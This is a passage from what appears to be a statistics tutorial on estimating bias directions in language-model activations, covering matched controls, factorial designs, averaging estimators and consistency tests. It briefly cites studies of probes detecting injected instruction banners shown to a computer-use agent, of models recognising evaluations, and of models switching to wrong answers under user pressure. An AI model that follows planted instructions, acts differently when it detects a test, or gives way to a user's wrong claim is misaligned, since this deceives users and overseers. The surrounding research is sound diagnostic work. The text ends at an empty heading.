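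Ovcharov subtracted one distance from another, which discards direction. In the two-coordinate example, the favourable note's displacement (3, 1) has a length of 3.16 and the neutral note's (3, 0) has a length of 3. The lengths differ by only 0.16, although the favourable content shifts the activations by 1. The distances can be equal even when the two notes shift the activations in different directions. It is better to subtract the vectors first and then measure the length of the result.

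### Comparing the biased input with the control directly

Comparing a biased input and its control separately with the clean input can't establish whether the two differ from each other. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) demonstrated this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* with a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by looking at screenshots. They took 80 recorded web-browsing tasks and, at one step of each, drew a banner on the screenshot with an instruction the user had not given. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations to tell screenshots with these banners from clean ones.

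The AUC (the chance that a random banner screen scores higher than a random clean one) was 0.998 on 20 banner screens and about 200 clean ones. This makes the score look like an almost perfect detector of unwanted instructions.

Li and colleagues then drew three control banners on the same screenshots, in the same position and colour. One had a harmless instruction of similar length, such as "Click OK to dismiss this onboarding tip now." Another had scrambled characters, and the third had no text. They scored all three with the same probe, without retraining it.

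| Banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC for the banners of interest against this control |
|---|---|---|
| Banner of interest | 0.998 | – |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated harmless banners from clean screens almost as well as it separated the banners of interest from clean screens, so most of the 0.998 AUC comes from the presence of a text banner. Some of the signal does depend on the wording, since the probe separated the banners of interest from the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.718 (95% interval 0.585 to 0.867) and scored the banner of interest higher in 18 of the 20 matched pairs. But it could not tell the banners of interest from scrambled characters that kept the same capitals and punctuation (95% interval for the AUC 0.327 to 0.647). The samples are small, and there were only five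 harmless texts.

A poorly matched control would have supported the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues first tried harmless banners with the same geometry but a different colour, length and register. The probe barely separated these from clean screens (AUC 0.537), which would suggest that harmless banners hardly affect it.

The direct comparison is also limited because Li and colleagues trained the probe only to tell banners from clean screens, not to distinguish one kind of banner from another. An AUC near 0.5 on scrambled text therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack information about the kind of banner. To look for that information, a researcher can train a new probe on banners of interest and their matched controls, or compute the mean displacement between them.

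### The two-by-two design

A two-by-two design varies the edit and its content independently. With h for the activation, the first index for the edit and the second for the content, the four inputs are:

| | Neutral content | Biased content |
|---|---|---|
| Edit absent | h₀₀ | h₀₁ |
| Edit present | h₁₀ | h₁₁ |

If the bias comes from a reviewers' note, it is hard to write an input that has the biased content but no edit, because the note carries the verdict. One solution is to put the verdict in a line that every input already contains, changing "Status: reviewed" to "Status: rejected", and to make the edit a neutral note that is either present or absent. Without this change, there are only three inputs to compare: no note, a neutral note and a biased note. These are enough to estimate the effect of the note and the effect of its content, but not whether the two effects interact.

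With all four inputs, the effects for each item are

edit = ½[(h₁₀ − h₀₀) + (h₁₁ − h₀₁)]

content = ½[(h₀₁ − h₀₀) + (h₁₁ − h₁₀)]

interaction = (h₁₁ − h₁₀) − (h₀₁ − h₀₀)

The interaction is zero if the content shifts the activations equally with and without the edit. The usual displacement, h₁₁ − h₀₀, is exactly the edit effect plus the content effect, so it can't separate them.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied these formulas to activations. The two factors were whether a model's answer was correct and whether the model endorsed it, meaning judged it correct when asked later. Researchers who look for a truth direction usually compare correct answers with wrong ones, but models mostly endorse their correct answers, so the two factors change together. Lu took the difference between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones, and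 tested this direction on cases where the factors disagreed. After the early layers, wrong answers that the model endorsed usually scored higher than correct answers that it rejected, so the supposed truth direction mostly tracked the model's judgement. Lu compared groups of existing answers rather than assigning edits, so other differences between the groups may contribute to the result.

Interactions can be large. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a correct answer, a follow-up in English named a wrong option, either as a candidate or as the correct answer, and either did or did not ask the model to verify independently. These are the shares of replies that switched to the wrong option, averaged over three wordings:

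| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Option named as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Option stated to be correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Calling the option correct added about 20 percentage points without the request to verify and about 40 with it. The average, 30.4 points, is not close to either effect. A researcher who had added "verify independently" to every prompt, assuming it was harmless, would have roughly doubled the measured effect. These results are about the model's answers, but the same could happen with activations.

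Crossing two factors controls for only those two. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the displacement caused by a user's stated belief. They crossed the belief (present or neutralised) with the answer supplied in the prompt (agreeing or disagreeing with the belief), and subtracted activations only between prompts with the same answer. They also balanced which answer label agreed with the belief. Together, these steps keep the answer's identity and position out of the mean displacement. But the researchers made the neutral prompts by removing the belief, so the displacement still includes whatever effect any personal remark from the user would have. Adding a harmless remark of equal length to the neutral prompts would remove that effect.

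Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to question evidence that models can tell tests from real use. Earlier studies had trained probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova crossed purpose with format:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from standard benchmarks | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
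| Free text | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Chat messages |

The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. To match the lengths, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of chat messages for each range, which gave 1,076 questions and 1,076 messages in total. The other two sets did not match as closely.

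A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and chat messages classified 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as tests, and none of the dialogue lines. Some rewrites had accidentally included a filled-in "Answer:" field, and removing it raised the share from 55–70% to about 94%. To separate format from genre, Devbunova also had a model rewrite the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their format. The probe classified almost none of these as tests, so it was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

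When Devbunova trained a probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted purpose, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. She concludes that a probe can learn the purpose once format is balanced. However, both sets labelled as real use came from the same collection of chats, while the tests came from other sources, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. The rewriting, meant to change only the format, may also have changed the purpose, which is the feature under study. A chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question with four options is arguably a test question, in which case part of the first probe's 94.5% error rate comes from correct answers.

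### Several controls instead of one neutral edit

No control edit is perfectly neutral, because every sentence means something. For example, "87% of reviewers read this on Tuesday" may make an answer seem popular. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages affect a model's judgements. In its neutral condition, the earlier messages contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts on other items, but this condition could not separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of having any history. A second control used a history of simple factual questions and answers, and both models tested still shifted toward "no".

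The best approach is to use several control edits, each neutral in a different way. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a brain-imaging method, similarly recommends using a variety of control conditions to check that a response is specific to the task of interest.

The measured effect of an edit's content can depend heavily on the choice of control. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) added French–English vocabulary facts to English test questions for a small French language model, and average scores rose by 2.33 percentage points. Unrelated facts raised them by 2.60 points and tautologies by 1.60. The effect of the vocabulary content is therefore −0.27 points relative to unrelated facts and +0.73 relative to tautologies. A study using only the tautologies as a control might have reported a small benefit from the vocabulary, but the range across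 both controls includes zero.

The exact choice of control can also make little difference, as it did in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper tested a structured form that made models separate facts, rules of thumb and emotions. Three sham forms had the same structure, but one had labels such as "color" and "animal", another had labels such as "time" and "place", and the third had meaningless symbols. On the main measure, the sham forms differed from one another by less than 0.07 standard deviations, while the real form scored 0.97 to 1.36 standard deviations above them.

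For activations, the researcher can run every item with every control edit and compute a separate difference for each. Suppose that the unfavourable note's displacement is (3, −1), and that three control notes of equal length give these results:

| Control note | Its displacement | Unfavourable minus control | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… read this on Tuesday" | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.00 |
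| "… opened this at home" | (2.8, 0.3) | (0.2, −1.3) | 1.32 |
| "… printed this in blue" | (3.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.8) | 0.81 |

The estimated effect of the verdict has a length between 0.81 and 1.32, depending on which control the unfavourable note is compared with. The controls differ from one another by 0.22 to 0.58, which indicates how far an arbitrary change of wording moves the activations. These ranges do not overlap, so the researcher can conclude that the note's displacement contains more than the effect of an arbitrary change of wording.

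The differences tend to point the same way even if the biased note is no more special than the controls, because every difference contains the same biased activation. The cosines between them are therefore less informative than they look. If all the notes had unrelated effects of equal length, the cosine between any two differences would be about 0.5, not 0.

A control that involves random choices should also be repeated. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested a measure of how similar comments in political Reddit forums are by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length from the whole collection, which preserved only length. It did this fifty times. The original gap between right-leaning and left-leaning users was 0.0089. The random replacements produced an average gap of 0.0072, with a standard deviation of 0.0007, so length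 alone reproduced 81% of the result. The gap was statistically significant in 58% of the fifty draws, so a single draw could easily have been misleading.

Researchers should choose the control edits before looking at the activations and report the results for all of them. Otherwise they can easily keep only the control that gives the largest effect.

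## Averaging the displacement vectors

Each pair gives one displacement vector, and researchers usually need a single vector that summarises all of them. Most use the mean. Others use a geometric median, a principal component or the normal to a classifier's decision boundary. These methods can give vectors that point in very different directions, even for the same pairs.

### The mean and the pairing identity

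The mean displacement over N pairs is

d̄ = (d₁ + … + d_N) / N

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no other single vector has a smaller average squared distance to the displacements. For any candidate v,

average of ‖d_i − v‖² = ‖v − d̄‖² + average of ‖d_i − d̄‖²

Only the first term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The second term can still be large, so the best single vector may resemble none of the individual displacements.

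The mean displacement, as noted earlier, equals the average biased activation minus the average clean one:

(1/N) Σ [h(biased_i) − h(clean_i)] = (1/N) Σ h(biased_i) − (1/N) Σ h(clean_i)

Addition can be done in any order, so reshuffling which clean input goes with which biased input leaves the mean the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the two formulas interchangeably.

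Writing the texts in pairs helps because both sides then have the same content. Let B and C be one coordinate of the biased and clean activations. If the pairs are independent of one another,

variance of the mean = [Var(B) + Var(C) − 2·Cov(B, C)] / N

The covariance measures how much B and C vary together across pairs, and it is zero for two unrelated sets of texts. Suppose that, summed over all coordinates, B and C each have a variance of 500 and their covariance is 450. The displacements then have a total variance of 500 + 500 − 2 × 450 = 100, compared with 1,000 for unrelated texts. The paired design therefore needs a tenth as many inputs to reach the same precision.

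A script that mixes up the pairs will still compute the correct mean, but it will estimate the variance as 1,000 instead of 100. The error is easy to miss because the main result looks right.

The identity also requires every input to count equally. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* averages over all the tokens in each set of responses, so a 300-token response counts ten times as much as a 30-token one. Someone measuring a displacement over several tokens can avoid this by averaging them within each input first. The paper's nearest-neighbour matching can also use the same activation several times on one side. The mean of the matched differences then no longer equals the difference between the two sets' means.

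### The noise floor

The mean displacement of a finite sample is, on average, too long. Write each displacement as d_i = μ + e_i, where μ is the true mean displacement and e_i is the pair's deviation from it. Then d̄ = μ + ē, where ē is the average deviation, and

‖d̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·ē + ‖ē‖²

Over repeated samples, the middle term averages to zero. The last term does not, because a squared length can't be negative. Let V be the total variance, which is the variance of the displacements summed over all coordinates. For independent pairs, the products of different pairs' deviations average to zero, so only N terms of size V remain, divided by N²:

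expected ‖d̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + V/N

The term V/N is the noise floor. These are the results for a true length of 2 and a total variance of 100:

| Pairs | Expected squared length | Its square root | Square root if μ = 0 | Approximate cosine with μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 2.06 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

With 25 pairs, a feature that has no effect would typically produce a mean displacement of length 2, the same length as the true effect in this example. The noise floor also distorts comparisons between types of bias. If one type has 25 pairs and another has 400, the first will look stronger even when the true displacements are equally long.

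To correct the length, the researcher can split the pairs at random into two halves, average each half separately, and take the inner product of the two means:

expected d̄_A · d̄_B = ‖μ‖²

The deviations in the two halves are independent, so their inner product averages to zero. With 24 pairs, each half has 12, and the expected squared length of each half's mean is 4 + 100/12 = 12.3, but the expected inner product of the two means is 4. A single split gives a noisy estimate, so it is better to average over all possible equal splits, which gives the same result as averaging d_i · d_j over every two different pairs i and j. The estimate can be negative when the true displacement is small, and the researcher should report it unchanged, because replacing negative values with zero would bring back the upward bias. The correction applies only to the length and doesn't make the direction of d̄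 more accurate.

In this example, the total variance is 25 times the squared true length. Braun's results suggest that this ratio is realistic. He recorded 500 displacements for each of 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and compared the means of random subsets with the mean of all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. With a ratio of 25, the expected values are 0.92 and 0.95. But each subset was part of the 500 it was compared with, which raises the cosine. At the same ratio, the expected cosine between the mean of 150 pairs and the true direction is 0.93.

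### Outliers and the geometric median

A single extreme pair can shift the mean a lot. If nine displacements are (2, 0) and a tenth is (2, 100), perhaps because a script read the wrong token, the mean is (2, 10).

The geometric median is the vector v that minimises the sum of distances, Σ‖d_i − v‖, instead of squared distances. In this example it is (2, 0), because moving one unit toward the outlier would shorten one distance by one unit and lengthen the nine others by one unit each. *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust Data Pruning* (2024) gives its breakdown point as one half, which means that faulty data can't move it arbitrarily far as long as they make up less than half of the set.

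The geometric median can hide a real effect. If a reviewers' note shifts 10 pairs out of 100 by (20, 0) and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean is (2, 0) but the geometric median is (0, 0). In thousands of dimensions, random variation tends to put all the displacements at a similar distance from their centre, so they have nearly equal influence and the geometric median is very close to the mean. Agreement between the two suggests that a few extreme pairs are not responsible for the result, but it is little help in detecting confounds that every pair contains.

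In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how much bad data the ordinary mean can include before steering fails. They built steering vectors for six behaviours in three models from 800 pairs each, and corrupted part of the data. Steering mostly still worked with 10% to 20% of the pairs corrupted. Corrupting the data with random sentences shortened the vector but barely changed its direction.

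Swapping the two sides of some pairs also mainly shortened the vector, as simple algebra predicts. If a share p of otherwise typical pairs is the wrong way round, the expected mean is

(1 − p)μ − pμ = (1 − 2p)μ

If 20% of the pairs are swapped, the average vector still points in the right direction but is 40% shorter. This hardly matters for steering, where the user can multiply the vector by a larger number, but it is a serious error when measuring the size of the shift.

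Of the kinds of corruption Anderson and colleagues tested, replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour did the most damage, because it turned the vector toward that behaviour. A confound present in only some of the pairs would have a similar effect. One robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, repaired much of the damage from most kinds of corruption. Most of the other robust averages they tried did not, so the pairs still need to be checked even when a robust average is used.

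### Principal components and the effect of centring

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector u along which a set of vectors has the largest average squared projection. The result depends on whether the software first centres the displacements by subtracting d̄ from each of them. Without centring, the quantity it maximises is

average of (u·d_i)² = (u·d̄)² + variance along u

Centring removes the first term and leaves only the variance. The first component is then the direction in which the pairs differ most from one another, whether or not they share a shift in that direction.

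Suppose half the displacements are (2, 1) and half are (2, −1). The mean is (2, 0). Centring them before PCA leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean shift. Without centring, the average squares are 4 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so the first component is (1, 0), the direction of the mean. But uncentred PCA also fails if the displacements vary enough between pairs. For (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average squares are 4 and 9, so the first component is again (0, 1).

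Im and Li point out that if every displacement is identical, centring reduces all of them to zero and the first component is undefined, so centred PCA would miss a perfectly consistent bias. It can find the right direction when the pairs all move the same way by different amounts, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), but the researcher usually doesn't know in advance whether they do.

Giving each displacement a random sign avoids the problem. Reversing a vector doesn't change its squared projection, and the randomly signed displacements average close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. This is useful because many standard PCA routines centre the data automatically.

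*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions with confusing names. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, so each displacement d enters the analysis as both d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so the result has the same direction as uncentred PCA on the displacements. "Diff PCA" analyses the displacements directly, which loses their shared shift if the underlying routine centres them.

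PCA also leaves the sign of u undetermined and gives no length. EasySteer reverses u if the positive inputs have a lower average projection on it than the negative ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) centres the displacements, combines the leading components, and rescales the result to the length of the mean displacement. The rescaled vector looks comparable to the mean because it has the same length, but its direction comes from how the pairs differ from one another.

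Im and Li tested steering on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the mean steered better than the first component for all seven. For refusal, accuracy was 90% with the mean and 64% with the component. Some of the gap may come from length rather than direction, because they gave the component a length of 1 and multiplied each vector by at most 3, which may have been too weak. However, in their plots for another behaviour, the component also failed to separate positive from negative examples.

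In their study of AI judges, Xu and colleagues write that they computed the mean, the geometric median and the first component from "centered" displacements. The mean of centered displacements is always zero, so this description can't be right for the mean, and it's unclear what they did for the other two.

"Centring" can also refer to a harmless step. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a model's average activation for general text from its average for one kind of text, such as fantasy stories. This removes an offset that all activations share. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports were all most closely associated with the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". A displacement vector doesn't contain this offset, because subtracting one activation in a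 minimal pair from the other cancels it.

### The normal of a separating plane

A linear classifier separates biased from clean activations with a plane, or its equivalent in many dimensions. The plane's normal, the vector at right angles to it, can also serve as a bias direction. Logistic regression and support vector machines both produce one. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has an explicit formula,

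w ∝ S⁻¹ d̄

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. If S is diagonal, the formula divides each coordinate of the mean displacement by that coordinate's variance.

Suppose the mean displacement is (2, 1) and the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 within each class. The LDA normal is proportional to (0.02, 1). The first coordinate moved the most, but it gets little weight because it also varies a lot for other reasons. The cosine between the normal and the mean displacement is only 0.47.

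This is useful for detecting biased inputs, but it doesn't describe how far the bias moved the activations. It also makes confounds more prominent. A one-token difference in length might shift a coordinate that normally varies little by a tiny but consistent amount, and the classifier would give that coordinate a large weight. With fewer inputs than dimensions, S has no inverse, so the result also depends on how the software stabilises the calculation.

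| Estimator | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Most measurements, especially of size | A few extreme pairs can dominate |
| Geometric median | Some pairs may be faulty | It can miss an effect limited to a minority of pairs |
| First component, uncentred or with random signs | The feature moves some pairs one way and others the opposite way | Variation between pairs can outweigh the shared shift |
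| First component, centred | The question is how pairs differ | It can miss the shared shift completely |
| Normal of a separating plane | The aim is to detect biased inputs | It favours small, regular differences |

Vicidomini's affirmative and negated statements, whose average displacements partly cancel when pooled, are a case for the uncentred component.

### Scaling and very large coordinates

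Some researchers scale each displacement to unit length before averaging, so that pairs with long displacements don't dominate. This discards the size of the effect and gives more weight to pairs whose activations barely moved, where the direction may be mostly noise. For example, the mean of (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) is (5, 0.05), but scaling them first gives (0.5, 0.5). In Braun's data, the lengths within each behaviour were distributed roughly symmetrically around a single peak, so scaling would probably have changed little. If the scaled and unscaled means point in different directions, examining the longest and shortest displacements can help explain why.

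A separate problem is that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate PCA, and scaling whole vectors doesn't fix this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found single activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. In models with such extreme values, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance at the affected layers. PCA will tend to return these coordinates whatever the biasing feature is, unless subtracting the paired activations happens to cancel them.

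A large coordinate shared by two displacements inflates their cosine. The displacements (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.92, but without the first coordinate it is 0. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports this effect in a comparison of how models represent negation in four languages. In Gemma models, one coordinate accounted for most of the length of the negation directions, and it substantially inflated the similarity between languages in two of the Gemma models. The study set that coordinate to zero before computing any cosines for Gemma.

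The researcher should use separate neutral texts to identify coordinates with extreme values, then report results with and without them, because removing them can remove part of the effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* distinguishes values that are huge only for particular tokens from coordinates that are extreme for most inputs. The second kind favours frequent words, so it could change as part of the effect if the biasing feature makes the next word more predictable. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation is a milder alternative, but the result then measures movement relative to normal variation, not distance in the model's activation space.

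### Keeping only the pairs whose answer changed

Many biasing edits don't change the model's answer. Xu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the judge's score moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction, because they reasoned that a pair with an unchanged score contains no scoring failure to explain.

The resulting vector answers a narrower question. If a share q of the pairs changed their answer, then

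mean of all pairs = q × (mean of changed pairs) + (1 − q) × (mean of unchanged pairs)

The mean displacement over the changed pairs describes the note's effect on inputs that were easy to sway. These may be answers of middling quality or on particular topics, and the mean includes any interaction between the note and those properties.

Selecting pairs can also add a component to the mean that the biasing feature did not cause on average. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the note and one for the score the judge is about to give. The note always adds 1 to the first coordinate. The second coordinate changes by −2, 0 or +2, each in a third of the pairs, for incidental reasons. These changes cancel in the mean over all pairs, which is (1, 0). The mean over only the pairs in which the score fell is (1, −2), whose cosine with the note's true effect is 0.45.

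This is a particular danger at the last token of a judge's prompt, where the next token is the score. Late layers have to represent the score the model is about to produce, and that score is lower on the biased side of every selected pair. The average displacement therefore includes a component for the lower score, which any other edit that lowered the score would also produce.

To train their classifiers, Xu and colleagues started with the pairs with lowered scores and kept only the biased inputs whose activations were farther from the centre of the clean group than 90% of clean activations were. Their distance measure accounts for the clean group's spread. This selection makes the classifier's task easier because it removes the biased inputs whose activations look most like clean ones. Even if the edit had no effect on the activations, about 10% of the inputs would pass this test.

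The simplest safeguard is to compute the mean displacement over all pairs, then separately for pairs where the model's answer changed and pairs where it didn't. If both groups shift in the same direction, the change of answer can't be the only explanation for the shift. It also helps to compare biased inputs with clean inputs on the same topics that received the same score. These are no longer minimal pairs, but they hold the output constant.

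### The label confound

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of an output label entering an averaged difference. Yuan and Vlachos asked models whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It was nearly always correct when asked whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it never identified the contradiction between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

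Yuan and Vlachos averaged the activations for successes and for failures at layer 13 of 16 and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector only on questions about contradictions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. On 500 questions where "entailment" was the right answer, the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. The successes had ended in one label and the failures in the other, so the vector largely represented the difference between the two label words rather than an improvement in the model's reasoning.

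Changing the estimator to PCA reduced accuracy to 44.2%. The timing of the effect also supports their explanation. Adding the vector only while the model wrote its final label produced the full improvement, but adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none.

The paper is inconsistent in two places. An appendix describes both groups as contradiction questions, with the successes taken from prompts with worked examples, while the main text describes the successes as almost entirely entailment questions. If the appendix is right, the groups also differed in length and format. The text also states that no steering strength restored the missing answers without damaging the correct ones, but a table reports perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, below the 1.5 used for the main test. The vector clearly pushed the model toward one label at full strength,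 but the paper does not establish whether it contained anything else.

In one control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels before averaging, and the resulting vector still changed "entailment" answers to "contradiction". They attribute this to the close link between success and the output label. A more specific explanation may be the noise floor. Randomly split groups have no true difference, but their averages still differ by chance, most of all along the direction in which the activations vary most. If that direction encodes the output label, rescaling the chance difference to a fixed length produces a label vector with a random sign.

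One of three proposed remedies is to balance the success and failure groups so that each contains both labels equally often, which makes the label cancel in the subtraction. This needs a model that sometimes succeeds on both kinds of question, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had no natural successes on contradictions. Another remedy is to project out the directions that the model's output layer uses for the label words. This removes the part of the vector that directly raises or lowers those words' scores, but not earlier signals that later layers turn into the label. Like projecting out word frequency, it can also remove a real effect of the bias.

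The third remedy, and the easiest to adapt to a judge model, is to swap the labels in some of the prompts so that the same judgement leads to different words. The prompt could define 10 as the best score in half of the pairs and 1 as the best in the other half. A reviewers' note that makes the judge harsher would then lower the number in one half and raise it in the other. If the judge follows both scales equally well, averaging the displacement vectors across the two halves cancels the effect of the number and keeps the effect of the harsher judgement.

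## Testing whether the pairs agree on a direction

Displacement vectors have a mean even if no two of them point the same way. Before calling that mean the direction of a bias, a researcher therefore has to measure how consistent the vectors' directions are and compare the result with what the same calculation gives when there is no bias.

### Measures of consistency

The most direct measure is the average cosine between the displacements of different pairs. If u_i is d_i scaled to unit length, then

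average cosine between pairs = (sum of u_i · u_j over all i ≠ j) / [N(N − 1)]

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) applied this measure to differences between static word embeddings, such as Paris minus France and Beijing minus China.

Researchers also use the cosine of each displacement with the mean of the others, the cosine between the means of two random halves of the pairs, and the share of the total squared length that lies along the first principal component or the first few. The cosine between halves measures how reliable the mean is, so it rises with the number of pairs even if the individual displacements stay as scattered as before. The share explained by a component does not depend on sign, so the first uncentred component explains 100% of the displacements (1, 0) and (−1, 0) even though they cancel completely. The first component must also explain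 at least 1/N of the total for N vectors, because they have at most N components. For the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender, that minimum is 10%.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, formalise agreement by modelling the unit-length differences u_i as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The best estimate of its centre is the direction of the sum of the u_i. The distribution has only one peak, so fitting it produces a central direction even when the differences form two opposed groups.

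### The 1/√N error

A common mistake is to compare each displacement with a mean that includes it. Suppose that N displacements all have length L and point in unrelated directions. The mean contains d_i/N, so its inner product with d_i is about L²/N. The mean's own length is about L/√N, and therefore

cos(d_i, d̄) ≈ (L²/N) / (L · L/√N) = 1/√N

With 25 pairs and no effect at all, the average cosine is about 0.2. Fournier and colleagues derived the general formula for displacements scaled to unit length:

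average cosine with the mean = √[1/N + (N − 1)/N × average cosine between pairs]

They had up to 50 word pairs for each relation, which gives a minimum of about 0.14 for unrelated differences.

Leaving each pair out of the mean it is compared with removes the error. For pair i, the mean of the others is (N·d̄ − d_i)/(N − 1), which avoids averaging again for each pair. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) does this for word pairs that name a part and its whole. It then takes each pair's inner product with the resulting direction and compares it to the inner products for randomly chosen word pairs.

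The earlier example, with a true mean displacement of length 2 and a total variance of 100, illustrates how much the measures differ. These are approximate expected values, and the last row assumes that the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions:

| Measure | No effect, 25 pairs | True length 2, 25 pairs | True length 2, 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between pairs | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
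| Average cosine with the mean, pair included | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average cosine with the mean, pair left out | 0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Cosine between the means of two halves | 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Share explained by the first component | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When the mean includes the pair being compared with it, 25 pairs with no effect score 0.20, the same as 400 pairs with a real effect. The first component is no better in small samples, where values of 0.08 and 0.10 are hard to tell apart.

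### A stable mean of scattered displacements

In this example, the average cosine between pairs is 4/(4 + 100), or about 0.04, and a typical displacement is about 79 degrees from the true direction. The mean of 400 pairs still has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction, because averaging removes most of the scatter. Another 400 pairs would give nearly the same mean, but this stability is not evidence that individual inputs move in similar directions.

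Even when the cosine is low, most inputs can move the same way along the true direction. If displacements average 2 along that direction and their total variance of 100 is spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation along the true direction is 1 and about 98% of displacements point forwards. If a quarter of the variance lies along the true direction instead, the standard deviation there is 5 and only about 66% do. It is therefore worth reporting the share of displacements that have a positive inner product with the mean of the others.

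Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar pattern in a published set of 204 contrasting questions that other researchers had used to check whether models represent being tested. The means of two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931, but the direction from a single question had a cosine of 0.138 with the direction from the full set.

Braun measured how well the displacements for each of the 36 behaviours agreed with their mean, then used each mean to steer the model on new questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the behaviour. Behaviours with better agreement had larger steering effects and fewer of these failures. Braun included each pair in the mean, but with 250 pairs this raises the measured agreement very little, since the minimum is only 0.06.

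Braun also divided the average length of the displacements by the length of their mean. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and over 4 for the least steerable. If all the displacements for a behaviour are equally long, their average cosine with the mean is 1 divided by this ratio, and the average cosine between two displacements is roughly the square of that. Ratios of 2 and 4 then correspond to average cosines of about 0.25 and 0.06 between displacements, so even the most steerable behaviours had displacements that were far from parallel.

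### Random signs

To judge whether an average cosine of, say, 0.04 is more than chance, a researcher needs a reference distribution, the range of values that the measure takes when the pairs have no shared direction. The easiest way to get one is to reverse displacements at random:

1. Compute the average cosine between pairs.
2. Multiply each displacement by +1 or −1, with equal probability, and compute the average again.
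3. Repeat this B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of repeats with an average at least as high as the original) / (B + 1).

Reversing a displacement is the same as swapping the labels "clean" and "biased" within that pair. It preserves the displacement's length and the line it lies along, so the reference set has the same outliers and dominant directions as the real data. The number of repeats, B, has to be large enough for the chosen threshold. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) first used 100 repeats and three comparisons. After correcting for the three comparisons, the smallest p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01, so they raised the number of repeats to 320.

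The calculation is valid if, without a shared effect, each displacement would be just as likely to point the opposite way. Luo and colleagues call this condition exchangeability within pairs. When only the biased input has an extra note, the condition fails even if the note is harmless, because any added text moves the activations. A small p-value then rules out random scatter but not an effect of length. Pairs that share a marker also need different treatment, because their displacements are not independent.

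### Shuffled partners

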